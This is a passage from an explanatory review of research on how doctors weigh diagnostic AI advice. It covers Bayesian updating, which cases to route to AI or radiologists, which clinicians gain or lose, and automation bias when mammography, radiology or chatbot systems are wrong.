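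Under Grether's equation, by contrast, AI output that multiplies the odds by 1.6 would move someone whose estimate is 50% to 61%, but someone whose estimate is 5% only to 8%. Kovach and colleagues found that two other rules fitted better. In one, people move part of the way towards a typical belief that matches the AI's recommendation. In the other, they make a similar move only if their belief isn't already consistent with the recommendation.

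These participants weren't doctors, and they saw a recommendation for one of two options, whereas the radiologists saw a probability. Agarwal and colleagues tested a more flexible equation on the radiologists and got much the same result as with the simple one. But their fitted model understated how much the AI changed radiologists' accuracy. For the first group in the table above, it predicted an improvement of 0.018, but the observed improvement was 0.095. Radiologists may react strongly when an AI contradicts a confident opinion, as the people judging photographs did, which could partly explain the gap.

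### Which cases should go to whom

Agarwal and colleagues next calculated whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI, based on the AI's probability. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and that the AI is free, and they varied the assumed cost of missing a finding.

For airspace opacity, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to a radiologist, up to 51%, and in most of these the radiologist shouldn't see the AI's output. The most accurate division of cases led to fewer costly errors than having unassisted radiologists read everything, and saved about $4.90 per patient.

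Few cases go to radiologists with AI because the AI helped them most when it predicted a probability close to zero, and in those cases the AI alone was even more accurate and radiologists were no faster with it. When the AI predicted a middling probability, radiologists did better than the AI alone, but seeing its prediction made them worse. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI.

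This calculation applies to one finding at a time. The same X-ray could have a confident AI prediction for one finding and an uncertain one for another, so a hospital would need a rule for the whole image. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew the AI had already handled the easy cases.

The shares also depend on CheXpert, which is an old system. A newer AI that gave fewer middling probabilities and was right when confident would leave fewer cases for radiologists. An AI that also used the clinical history would remove one of the radiologists' advantages, and its evidence would overlap more with theirs. The experiment can't show whether radiologists would still neglect this overlap after months of using the same system and learning where it goes wrong.

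### When overlap makes AI help or harm

If clinicians commonly ignore the overlap between an AI's information and their own, the AI's value depends on more than its accuracy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that, in general, extra information never makes a perfectly rational person's decisions worse on average, but it can if the person ignores how it overlaps with what they already know. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) worked out when this happens for a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely at the start.

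In their model, a person and an AI each have a collection of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person ignores the overlap completely, multiplies the AI's log odds by a level of trust, *t*, and adds the result to their own log odds. Capability measures the strength of all the clues that the person or the AI has. The results fall into three regions, which depend on the AI's capability divided by the person's:

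- *Impairment*, where the person does best alone. This happens when the ratio is below (*t* + 2λ − 2) / *t*.
- *Automation*, where the AI does best alone. This happens when the ratio is above [2*t* − 1 + √((2*t* − 1)² + 8*t*λ)] / 4*t*λ.
- *Complementarity*, which happens between the two limits.

The table applies these formulas to a person who is right 80% of the time without AI and converts the AI's capability into its accuracy.

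| Overlap | Trust | Person alone is best if the AI's accuracy is | Person with AI is best if it is | AI alone is best if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Full (1) | Never | Below 86% | Above 86% |
| 50% | Half (0.5) | Never | Below 84% | Above 84% |
| 90% | Full (1) | Below 77% | 77% to 81% | Above 81% |
| 90% | Half (0.5) | Below 74% | 74% to 81% | Above 81% |

In the model, with 50% overlap, the person benefits from any AI, even a weak one, although a very accurate AI would do better alone. With 90% overlap, the AI has to be almost exactly as accurate as the person for the two to do best together. A weaker AI mostly repeats what the person already knows and makes them too sure of it.

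Low trust can protect people who don't allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own. With 90% overlap, an AI that is 75% accurate worsens the decisions of someone who trusts it fully but slightly improves those of someone who trusts it half as much. When the AI is strong, however, people with low trust miss more of the improvement it could offer. Teaching doctors to trust AI more could therefore make their decisions worse if the AI mostly repeats what they can already see and they aren't taught to allow for that.

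Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, a study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The workers gave the AI about 28.5% of the weight they should have, close to the 26% for radiologists. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, and workers who used it were right 85.1% of the time, which puts GPT-4o in the automation region. With Llama, the two scores were too close to tell which was higher.

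However, Kong and colleagues used these data to reject the assumption that people completely ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, though they couldn't estimate how much overlap the workers allowed for. The estimated overlap was small, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so ignoring it would have done them little harm. Radiologists and an AI looking at the same X-ray probably share much more of their evidence, but nobody has yet fitted this model to doctors.

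### A study in which doctors weighed AI well

Colonoscopy provides a more encouraging example. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) had 21 endoscopists judge from 504 videos whether growths in the bowel were adenomas, a type that can turn into cancer. The endoscopists worked first without an AI diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with one from GI Genius version 3.0 on the screen. The study checked their answers against laboratory examination of the tissue, which avoids the doubts about expert panels.

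The endoscopists' odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 39% with the AI, and they did better with it than either they or the AI did alone. Correct advice from the AI made their odds of being right 3.5 times as high as without it, while wrong advice cut those odds by almost half. Both kinds of advice influenced them, but correct advice had the stronger effect.

Reverberi and colleagues also asked the endoscopists how confident they were in each diagnosis and how confident the AI seemed to be. They concluded that the endoscopists weighed their own diagnosis and the AI's by how reliable each seemed for that growth, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The display may have helped, because the AI's diagnosis could change during the video, and the endoscopists might have taken a label that kept changing as a sign not to rely on it.

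This doesn't necessarily contradict the chest X-ray results. Reverberi and colleagues didn't test whether the endoscopists allowed for overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, and in Kong's model people who ignore that overlap can still gain if much of the AI's evidence is new to them. The endoscopists also always used the AI in the second session, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

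## Which clinicians gain and which lose

Inexperienced doctors usually make more mistakes than experts, so a good AI has more to correct. Many studies have found that novices gain most from AI, and some conclude that it can close much of the gap between junior and senior doctors. But Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor skill reliably predicted which of 140 qualified radiologists would gain.

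### Evidence that novices gain most

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatology residents, to diagnose images of pigmented skin lesions by choosing from seven diagnoses. Participants worked in batches of 28 images, first without help and then with help from a ResNet34 image classifier that the researchers had trained.

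When the classifier gave a probability for each diagnosis, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. More experienced raters tended to gain less. The least experienced changed their diagnosis in 26.0% of cases and the experts in 14.7%. Experts who were confident in a diagnosis gained nothing (−0.7 points, confidence interval −6.8 to 5.4), but those who weren't confident gained 13.4 points, about as much as the average rater. Tschandl and colleagues inferred confidence from how quickly raters answered, and only 15 of the raters had more than ten years' experience.

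More experienced raters tended to gain slightly less. The correlation between experience and gain was −0.18, so experience accounted for only about 3% (the correlation squared) of the variation in gains.

Other comparisons between groups of clinicians show the same pattern. Krakowski and colleagues broke down their pooled skin cancer results by profession. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) tested a newer skin model, PanDerm, with 41 clinicians of low, medium and high competency. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, gives separate figures for generalists and expert dermatologists. Guo and colleagues compared junior and senior pathologists in their lung pathology trial of PulmoFoundation. The table shows gains in percentage points.

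| Source | Measure | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakowski and colleagues | Sensitivity | 13.0 (non-dermatologists) | 4.7 (dermatologists) |
| Krakowski and colleagues | Specificity | 10.8 (non-dermatologists) | 8.0 (dermatologists) |
| *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* | Sensitivity | 27.9 (generalists) | 2.1 (expert dermatologists) |
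| *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* | Accuracy | 17 (low competency) | 6 (high competency) |
| Guo and colleagues | Accuracy | 12.5 (juniors) | 4.4 (seniors) |

Some of this evidence overlaps, because Krakowski's review includes Tschandl's study and the review of reviews includes Krakowski's. Non-dermatologists raised fewer false alarms with AI in Krakowski's review, but generalists in the review of reviews raised more, and their specificity fell by 6.3 points. Part of the generalists' large gain in sensitivity may have come from calling more lesions cancerous.

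Experience matters especially for rare diseases, which a junior doctor may never have seen. In their March 2026 study of PULSE, Huang and colleagues sorted the 82 hormone and metabolic cases by how common each disease was. For diseases with an incidence below 0.001%, junior specialists were right only 25.6% of the time without AI, and their individual scores varied widely. After five of them saw PULSE's answers and reconsidered their diagnoses, all five scored between 46.7% and 50.0%.

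Those percentages fit 14 or 15 right answers out of 30. A score of about 50% on 30 cases has a standard error of 9 points, so the five scores would probably have been further apart if the five had answered independently. But they were mostly right and wrong on the same cases as PULSE, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 across all 82 cases. Their scores converged largely because they were following PULSE's answers, and since they finished at the same level, those who started lowest gained most.

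A senior specialist scored 65.9% on the full set without AI, 8.5 points higher than PULSE alone. Huang and colleagues didn't give this doctor PULSE's answers, so their study doesn't show whether an expert would have gained less than the juniors or lost accuracy.

### What complete beginners gain

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 336 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital who started with almost no skill at judging from CT scans whether lung nodules were cancerous. After a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, the students diagnosed 30 scans, half of which showed cancer. An AI system from the company LinkDoc outlined the nodules, described their features and estimated the probability of cancer. Used alone, it diagnosed 83.3% of the scans correctly.

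He's team randomly assigned 84 students to each of four groups.

| AI output in the workshop | AI output in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

Having AI in the test raised accuracy by 7.7 points for students who hadn't seen it in the workshop and 10.3 points for those who had, although the difference between these gains could be due to chance. Students who saw AI only in the test raised fewer false alarms, but their sensitivity fell by 9 points, a drop that did not occur among students who had AI both times.

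The workshop seems to have made students more likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right, but not when it was wrong. Students who had seen the AI's output in the workshop rejected its correct answers 16% of the time, compared with 23% for the other students. Both groups rejected its wrong answers about two-thirds of the time.

Some of the benefit also remained after the AI was removed. In a second experiment, He and colleagues gave 80 students AI output for their first 15 cases and none for the next 15. On those later cases, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for students who had never had AI. The results show that novices gain, but neither experiment included experienced radiologists, so we can't tell whether novices gain more than experts.

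Small studies can easily suggest the opposite. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that the accuracy of five senior clinicians rose from 56% to 80% with a tool called AICare, while that of three junior clinicians fell from 73.3% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant. The juniors had also outscored the seniors without AI, which suggests that groups this small are a poor guide to junior and senior doctors in general.

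### Some radiologists gained and others lost

Yu and colleagues used data from 140 of the radiologists in Agarwal's chest X-ray experiment, covering all 15 findings for which CheXpert gave a probability.

They too measured error as the distance from the expert panel, but they used the panel's average probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, instead of its yes-or-no verdict. To calculate the effect of AI, they subtracted each radiologist's average error with AI from their average error without it, so a positive number means that AI helped.

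The estimated effects ranged from −1.295 to 1.440. They were small partly because many findings were rare, and radiologists make little error when they correctly rule a finding out. Without AI, radiologists' average errors were only about 6 to 14 points, so a change of 1.4 points was at least a tenth of a radiologist's error. On the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from −8.9 to 5.6.

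Chance alone would produce some spread. Most of the radiologists read 30 patients with AI and a different 30 without it, so some would have had easier cases in one condition. Yu and colleagues allowed for this using *empirical Bayes shrinkage*, which moves each radiologist's estimate towards the group average, with noisier estimates moving further.

For example, suppose the average effect is zero and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If a radiologist has a measured gain of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5, the revised estimate would be 1 point, because chance and real differences contribute equally to the variation in measured gains. With a standard error of 1, chance would contribute four times as much as real differences, and the estimate would shrink to 0.4 points.

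Pranav Rajpurkar, a senior author on the study, concludes in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* that "we should not look at radiologists as a uniform population".

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict which radiologists would gain. As a benchmark, they split the radiologists at the median effect, which a hospital could do only if it already knew the results. The upper half gained 0.47 points on average and the lower half lost 0.36, a gap of 0.83.

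The researchers looked for a similar gap using facts a hospital might know in advance: whether a radiologist had more than six years' experience, specialized in chest imaging or had used AI tools before. No single fact predicted the effect of AI, and neither did a model combining all three. Radiologists predicted to gain less improved by 0.09 points, and those predicted to gain more improved by 0.07. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.32, so a modest link is still possible.

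### How a bad day can look like a benefit

Comparing clinicians' unassisted skill with their gain from AI can create a false correlation, even though skill might seem a better predictor of that gain than years of experience.

In a hypothetical example, four equally good readers each get 80 out of 100 cases right on average. Luck raises or lowers each test score by 5. The readers take one test without AI and another with an AI that has no effect. The table shows the four equally likely combinations of luck.

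| Reader | Score without AI | Score with AI | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| B | 75 | 85 | +10 |
| C | 85 | 75 | −10 |
| D | 85 | 85 | 0 |

Suppose four readers are equally good and the AI has no effect. Readers A and B score 75 without AI and gain 5 points on average with it, while readers C and D score 85 and lose 5. These scores make it look as if AI helps weak readers and harms strong ones. But A and B scored 75 because they had a bad day, so their next score was likely to be higher with or without AI. This effect is called *regression to the mean*.

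The problem is that the unassisted score does two jobs. It measures the reader's skill and also serves as the starting point for the gain, so bad luck makes the reader look both less skilled and more helped by AI. If the AI's true benefit is unrelated to skill, and luck in one test is independent of luck in the other, the false link has a slope of:

variance due to luck / (variance due to luck + variance in true skill)

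The slope is how much more a reader appears to gain for each point lower they score without AI. In the example, all the variation in scores is due to luck, so the slope is 1, and readers who scored 10 points lower seemed to gain 10 points more. In a real study, longer tests reduce the variance due to luck, which weakens the false link between lower unassisted scores and larger gains.

*Split sampling* removes the problem by measuring skill and benefit on different cases. Suppose the researcher ranks readers using a third test, also taken without AI. A reader who scored 75 on it was unlucky, but is just as likely to have scored 75 as 85 on the unassisted test used to calculate the gain. Readers with low scores on the third test would average 80 both with and without AI, so they would show no gain. If weak readers really did gain more, the difference would still appear, because they would tend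 to score badly on both unassisted tests.

Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill without an extra test. For each patient that a radiologist had read without AI, they calculated the gain using the error on that patient, and measured skill on all the other patients the radiologist had read without AI. They also ran the analysis using the same patients for both, to see what difference it made.

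| Radiologist's unassisted error | Gain, using the same cases | Gain, using separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Second lowest | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Middle | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Second highest | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Highest | 0.41 | −0.42 |

When unassisted error and gain were measured on the same cases, each extra point of error was associated with 0.31 points more gain, a highly significant link, but there was no significant link when they were measured on separate cases. The estimate for the highest-error group is very uncertain (confidence interval −2.2 to 1.1), so the study doesn't rule out some extra benefit for weak radiologists.

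AI didn't close the gap between radiologists either. Those who were more accurate without it were generally still more accurate with it.

### Why the studies disagree

Regression to the mean can't explain most of the evidence on novices. Tschandl and colleagues grouped raters by the experience they reported, and used separate screening tests to check that their skills matched it. Krakowski and colleagues grouped readers by profession, which doesn't depend on how well a reader performed in the study.

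Chance is more of a problem in studies that rank readers by their unassisted scores. Huang and colleagues compared each specialist's scores on the same few rare diseases before and after the specialist saw PULSE's answers, so chance may have exaggerated some of the largest gains. Chance may also have affected the fracture review by Qin and colleagues, where the studies with the lowest unassisted sensitivity had the largest gains, but it should matter less there because each study averages many readings.

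The order of the readings is another possible source of error. In nine of the 12 studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed, readers diagnosed each case first without AI and then with it. If novices benefit more than experts from a second look, some of the difference in their gains may come from the second look rather than from AI. This is less likely to explain Tschandl's results, because the raters in that study who saw only a probability of cancer, or a set of similar images, also had a second look and their accuracy didn't improve.

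The findings probably conflict mainly because the studies cover different ranges of skill. Without AI, the dermatologists in Krakowski's review detected 82% of skin cancers and the non-dermatologists 66%. Yu and colleagues compared radiologists with other radiologists, who are likely to differ much less. Even across Tschandl's wider range, experience explained little of the variation between individuals. A hospital could reasonably expect students as a group to gain more than specialists but still be unable to tell which of two specialists would gain more.

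The gain also depends on the AI, which can improve a weak reader's accuracy a lot only if its advice is good and the reader takes it. PulmoFoundation was rarely wrong and helped every pathologist in its trial. CheXpert produced almost no average benefit, so there was less benefit for experience or skill to predict.

### Radiologists who know how accurate they are

An accurate radiologist has fewer mistakes for AI to correct, but may be better at judging when to accept its advice. These two effects could partly cancel out, so an analysis that looked only at accuracy could miss both. Martin investigated this using data from all 227 radiologists in Agarwal's experiment.

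Martin looked at *calibration*, which here means how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. A radiologist who puts the chance of pneumonia at 20% is in effect answering "no" with 80% confidence. If a radiologist's average confidence is 95% but only 90% of their answers are right, the gap is 5 points.

Like Yu and colleagues, Martin measured these traits on one set of patients and the benefit of AI on another. The table shows how the gain in accuracy from AI changed, in percentage points, when a trait was one standard deviation higher.

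| Traits in the analysis | Unassisted accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.34 (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.01 (p = 0.96) |
| Both | −0.69 (p = 0.005) | +0.49 (p = 0.026) |

Less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar calibration, and better-calibrated radiologists gained more than others with similar accuracy. Calibration alone did not predict who gained more because accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated (the figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.7), so the two effects offset each other.

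Martin's estimates imply that a radiologist whose accuracy is one standard deviation below average and whose calibration is one above would gain about 1.7 points, compared with an average gain of 0.52. This combination is rare because the two traits are correlated.

Caplin and colleagues had already found the same pattern outside medicine, in an experiment where people judged ages from photographs. Less able participants gained more from AI help, and regression to the mean doesn't explain this because the experiment measured ability and benefit on separate images. Experiments by Kovach and colleagues, using the same task, suggest why calibration might matter. Participants who were more confident in their own judgement seemed to give the AI less weight, so overconfident people may ignore good advice.

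Martin's result is tentative. He did not preregister the analysis, and neither trait was a significant predictor in a subset of 140 radiologists intended to approximate Yu's sample. The link with calibration lost significance when calibration was measured in two other ways, though it became stronger when other radiologists' readings replaced the expert panel as the reference standard.

### Giving AI only to some doctors

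Yu's evidence suggests that a hospital that gave CheXpert only to its less experienced radiologists would have done about as well by choosing radiologists at random. Even giving the AI only to the half who gained most would have reduced the average error across all the radiologists by just 0.24 points or so, compared with 0.06 points if everyone had used it.

Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with the AI on cases similar to the hospital's own. This would take many cases. In Martin's data, the gain on a single patient had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. If a radiologist read 50 patients with and without AI, the standard error of their average gain would be about 1.3 points, more than twice the average gain. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take about 350 patients, and the hospital might have to repeat the test after each major software update.

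Waiting for radiologists to get used to the software may not help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed the introduction of AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs between 2019 and 2022 and found that radiologists continued to differ widely in how they responded to it.

The case for giving AI to students, or to generalists doing work that specialists usually do, is stronger, provided the AI is much more accurate than they are. However, the least experienced raters in Tschandl's study tended to accept the AI's answer even when they had been confident in a different one, so novices could be more easily misled when the AI is wrong.

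Choosing which cases to use AI for may be more effective than choosing which doctors get it. When CheXpert's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, seeing it reduced radiologists' errors by an average of 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points away, which was rare, their errors increased by 16.8 points. A hospital can't know in advance which predictions are that far off, but it can see how confident each one is. It could consider showing radiologists only the confident negative predictions, the kind that helped them in Agarwal's analysis.

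## What happens when the AI is wrong

CheXpert's worst predictions made radiologists much less accurate, but they were too rare to show much about how doctors respond to AI mistakes. To study this, researchers collect cases that a real system got wrong, or make up wrong answers and tell doctors that an AI produced them.

An AI's mistake can lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis in two ways. If the AI flags disease that isn't there, the doctor may report it. If the AI misses disease that is there, the doctor may search less carefully or dismiss something they had noticed. A chatbot that names the wrong disease can cause both errors at once, because the doctor may treat a disease the patient doesn't have and overlook the real one.

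### When the AI marks nothing

The first evidence of harm from an AI failing to mark cancers on mammograms was unexpected. It came from *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), a follow-up to a British trial of the R2 ImageChecker M100, an early system that marked suspicious areas on a printed copy of the mammogram. In the trial, the marks did not significantly change the average sensitivity or specificity of the 50 readers. But the software missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how readers respond when it misses one.

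The researchers therefore put together 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers from the original trial read them with the software's output and found 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. The new cancers might have been harder to see, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same mammograms without the software, and they found 68% of the cancers.

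| Cases | Number | Right decisions with software | Right decisions without software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, nothing marked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, something marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, nothing marked | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for cancers on mammograms that the software had left unmarked. It remained after the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram. For the remaining unmarked cases, 33% of decisions were right with the software, compared with 54% without it.

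However, the researchers had not assigned readers to the two groups at random. The group with the software also did 9 points worse on cancers that the software had marked correctly, where it should have helped, and recalled slightly fewer healthy women. Neither difference was significant overall, but these readers may have been less willing to recall women in general. If that accounts for the 9 points, the missing marks would account for about 16 of the 25 points on blank mammograms.

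A mammogram that ImageChecker left unmarked was reassuring because it was unusual. In an earlier evaluation, the software had placed an average of two marks on each case. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching too soon when they saw no marks. Others may have noticed a suspicious area and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it, although it was designed only to draw attention to areas, not to judge them.

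The readers had little idea how badly the software was doing. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire, and four of those ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the original trial, though the proportion had roughly doubled. Five found the software's marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, found a similar drop with a modern commercial system from Lunit. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

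Eye-tracking cameras showed that, in cases where the AI had missed the cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6% seems small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity, so readers may have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them. But the overall rate doesn't show whether they looked at the tumor itself.

Readers also did better on 14 healthy cases in which the AI had raised a false alarm. Their specificity on these cases rose from 21% to 39%, so they were recalling fewer women in both groups. Some of the lost sensitivity could reflect a general reluctance to recall in the second session, as with the readers in the 2004 study, although recalls fell by 32 percentage points for the missed cancers and by only 18 for the false alarms.

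The way the software displayed its marks may explain why a false alarm would make a reader less likely to recall a healthy woman. The software showed every area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so many marks came with a low score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A reader worried about a shadow may have taken a score of 35% as a sign that it was probably harmless.

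### When the AI raises a false alarm

Less experienced doctors may be more likely to believe an AI's false alarm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans. The AI had wrongly marked some scans that showed only harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

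Wrong suggestions also harmed the accuracy of more experienced readers in the best-known experiment with planted errors, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the experiment, 27 radiologists placed 50 mammograms in BI-RADS categories, a standard scale on which higher numbers generally mean greater suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers told them was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

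The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Radiologists | Number | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. On the 12 mammograms where it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for an average of 2.4, and very experienced ones for 5.5. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggested category that was too high. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that they had rated the system's accuracy at a median of 9 out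 of 10 and their own skill at 2.

These numbers don't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. Suppose inexperienced radiologists would have been right 50% of the time on their own. Right suggestions would then have raised their accuracy by 30 points, and wrong ones would have lowered it by 30. If they would have been right only 25% of the time, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by 55 points, and wrong ones would have lowered it by only 5. Both cases produce the same 60-point difference that the experiment measured.

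Some of the wrong answers might not have mattered to a patient. Categories 1 and 2 both describe a mammogram without suspicious findings, so confusing them would usually not change the patient's care. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the results directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

### From the category to the decision

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) measured whether wrong AI output changed how doctors classified a case and what they would do next. Twenty radiology residents in Türkiye read written reports of 15 fictional breast cases, without any images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo generated the cases, and two radiologists checked them and set the right answers. Each report came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer.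 Each resident saw the right estimate for some cases and an estimate that was off by at least 33 percentage points for others.

| Residents | Decision | Estimate right | Estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Category | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| All | Next step, such as a biopsy | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Early-stage | Category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage | Next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | Category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
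| Advanced | Next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Across all residents, the wrong estimates had a larger effect on the choice of next step (16.7 points, p = 0.008) than on the choice of category (10.7 points, p = 0.060). The study didn't test whether these effects differed, and with 150 answers per condition the gap could easily be due to chance. But the result is a reason not to judge safety by classification alone, since a resident can choose the right category and still decide against a biopsy because of a wrong estimate.

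The percentages imply 25 fewer correct next steps with wrong estimates than with right ones, and the ten early-stage residents account for 24 of them. In the cancer cases, their share of correct next steps fell from 92% with right estimates to 48% with wrong ones. The advanced residents had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, which may have protected them, but so may their extra years in radiology. This study too had no unassisted condition, so the falls combine the loss of help from right estimates with the harm from wrong ones.

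### A model that is wrong about one kind of patient

An AI can also make the same kind of error repeatedly, for example because it has learned to associate old age with a disease. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such systematic bias on clinicians in 13 US states in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. The clinicians diagnosed written cases with AI predictions, and the researchers randomly assigned them to see those predictions with or without explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that the model had used.

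Unlike the two breast studies, this one measured the clinicians' accuracy without AI, so it can show whether AI helped or harmed their diagnoses. A standard model's predictions, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points above that baseline. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

The explanations did not prevent the harm, even though they revealed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw bone highlighted in a case about a different problem had a reason to discard the prediction, but had to recognize that the bone was irrelevant and treat this as a warning about the model.

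### Wrong advice from a chatbot

A chatbot's wrong answer comes with reasons that doctors may find convincing. Qazi and colleagues, who ran the GPT-4o trial in Pakistan that found a large gain, studied this danger in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026). All 44 physicians in the study had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

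Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's prepared recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced by MedPath, the errors would be subtle, but trained doctors should be able to identify them.

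Physicians who received unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was also right less often among physicians who received flawed advice, by 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

Each flawed recommendation probably lowered scores by more than 14 points, because the advice contained errors in only three of the treatment group's six cases. If the 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, and the errors lowered scores only on those three, the loss on each of the three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

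The trial can't show that flawed advice was worse than no advice. Physicians in this trial scored 73.3% when half of the advice was flawed, while similar physicians in Pakistan averaged only 42.6% without AI in the earlier trial. The comparison is rough because the cases may not have been equally hard, but physicians may well have done better with this unreliable chatbot than they would have alone. The trial also can't show that the training failed, because every physician in both trials received it. The same group later tested a behavioral nudge with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

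### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same harm

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in reply that the trial had found the ordinary effect of wrong information. In their view, a colleague who gave the same bad advice would mislead physicians just as much, so the result is not specific to AI.

This disagreement is partly about what "automation bias" means. A physician who drops a correct answer on an AI's advice shows automation bias even if a colleague's advice would have had the same effect. But the trial doesn't fully establish automation bias, because it didn't record what the physicians would have concluded on their own.

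To test the reply directly, the trial would have needed a third group that received the same flawed text labeled as a colleague's work. If that group's scores had fallen as far, the AI label would not be responsible for the harm, whereas a smaller fall would mean that physicians were deferring to the AI in particular. A fourth group, given no advice, would have shown whether flawed advice is worse than none. A small Japanese trial in 2021, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, included such a group. It gave 11 physicians an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each of 16 cases, while 11 others worked without a list. In 8 of the cases, the list lacked the right diagnosis.

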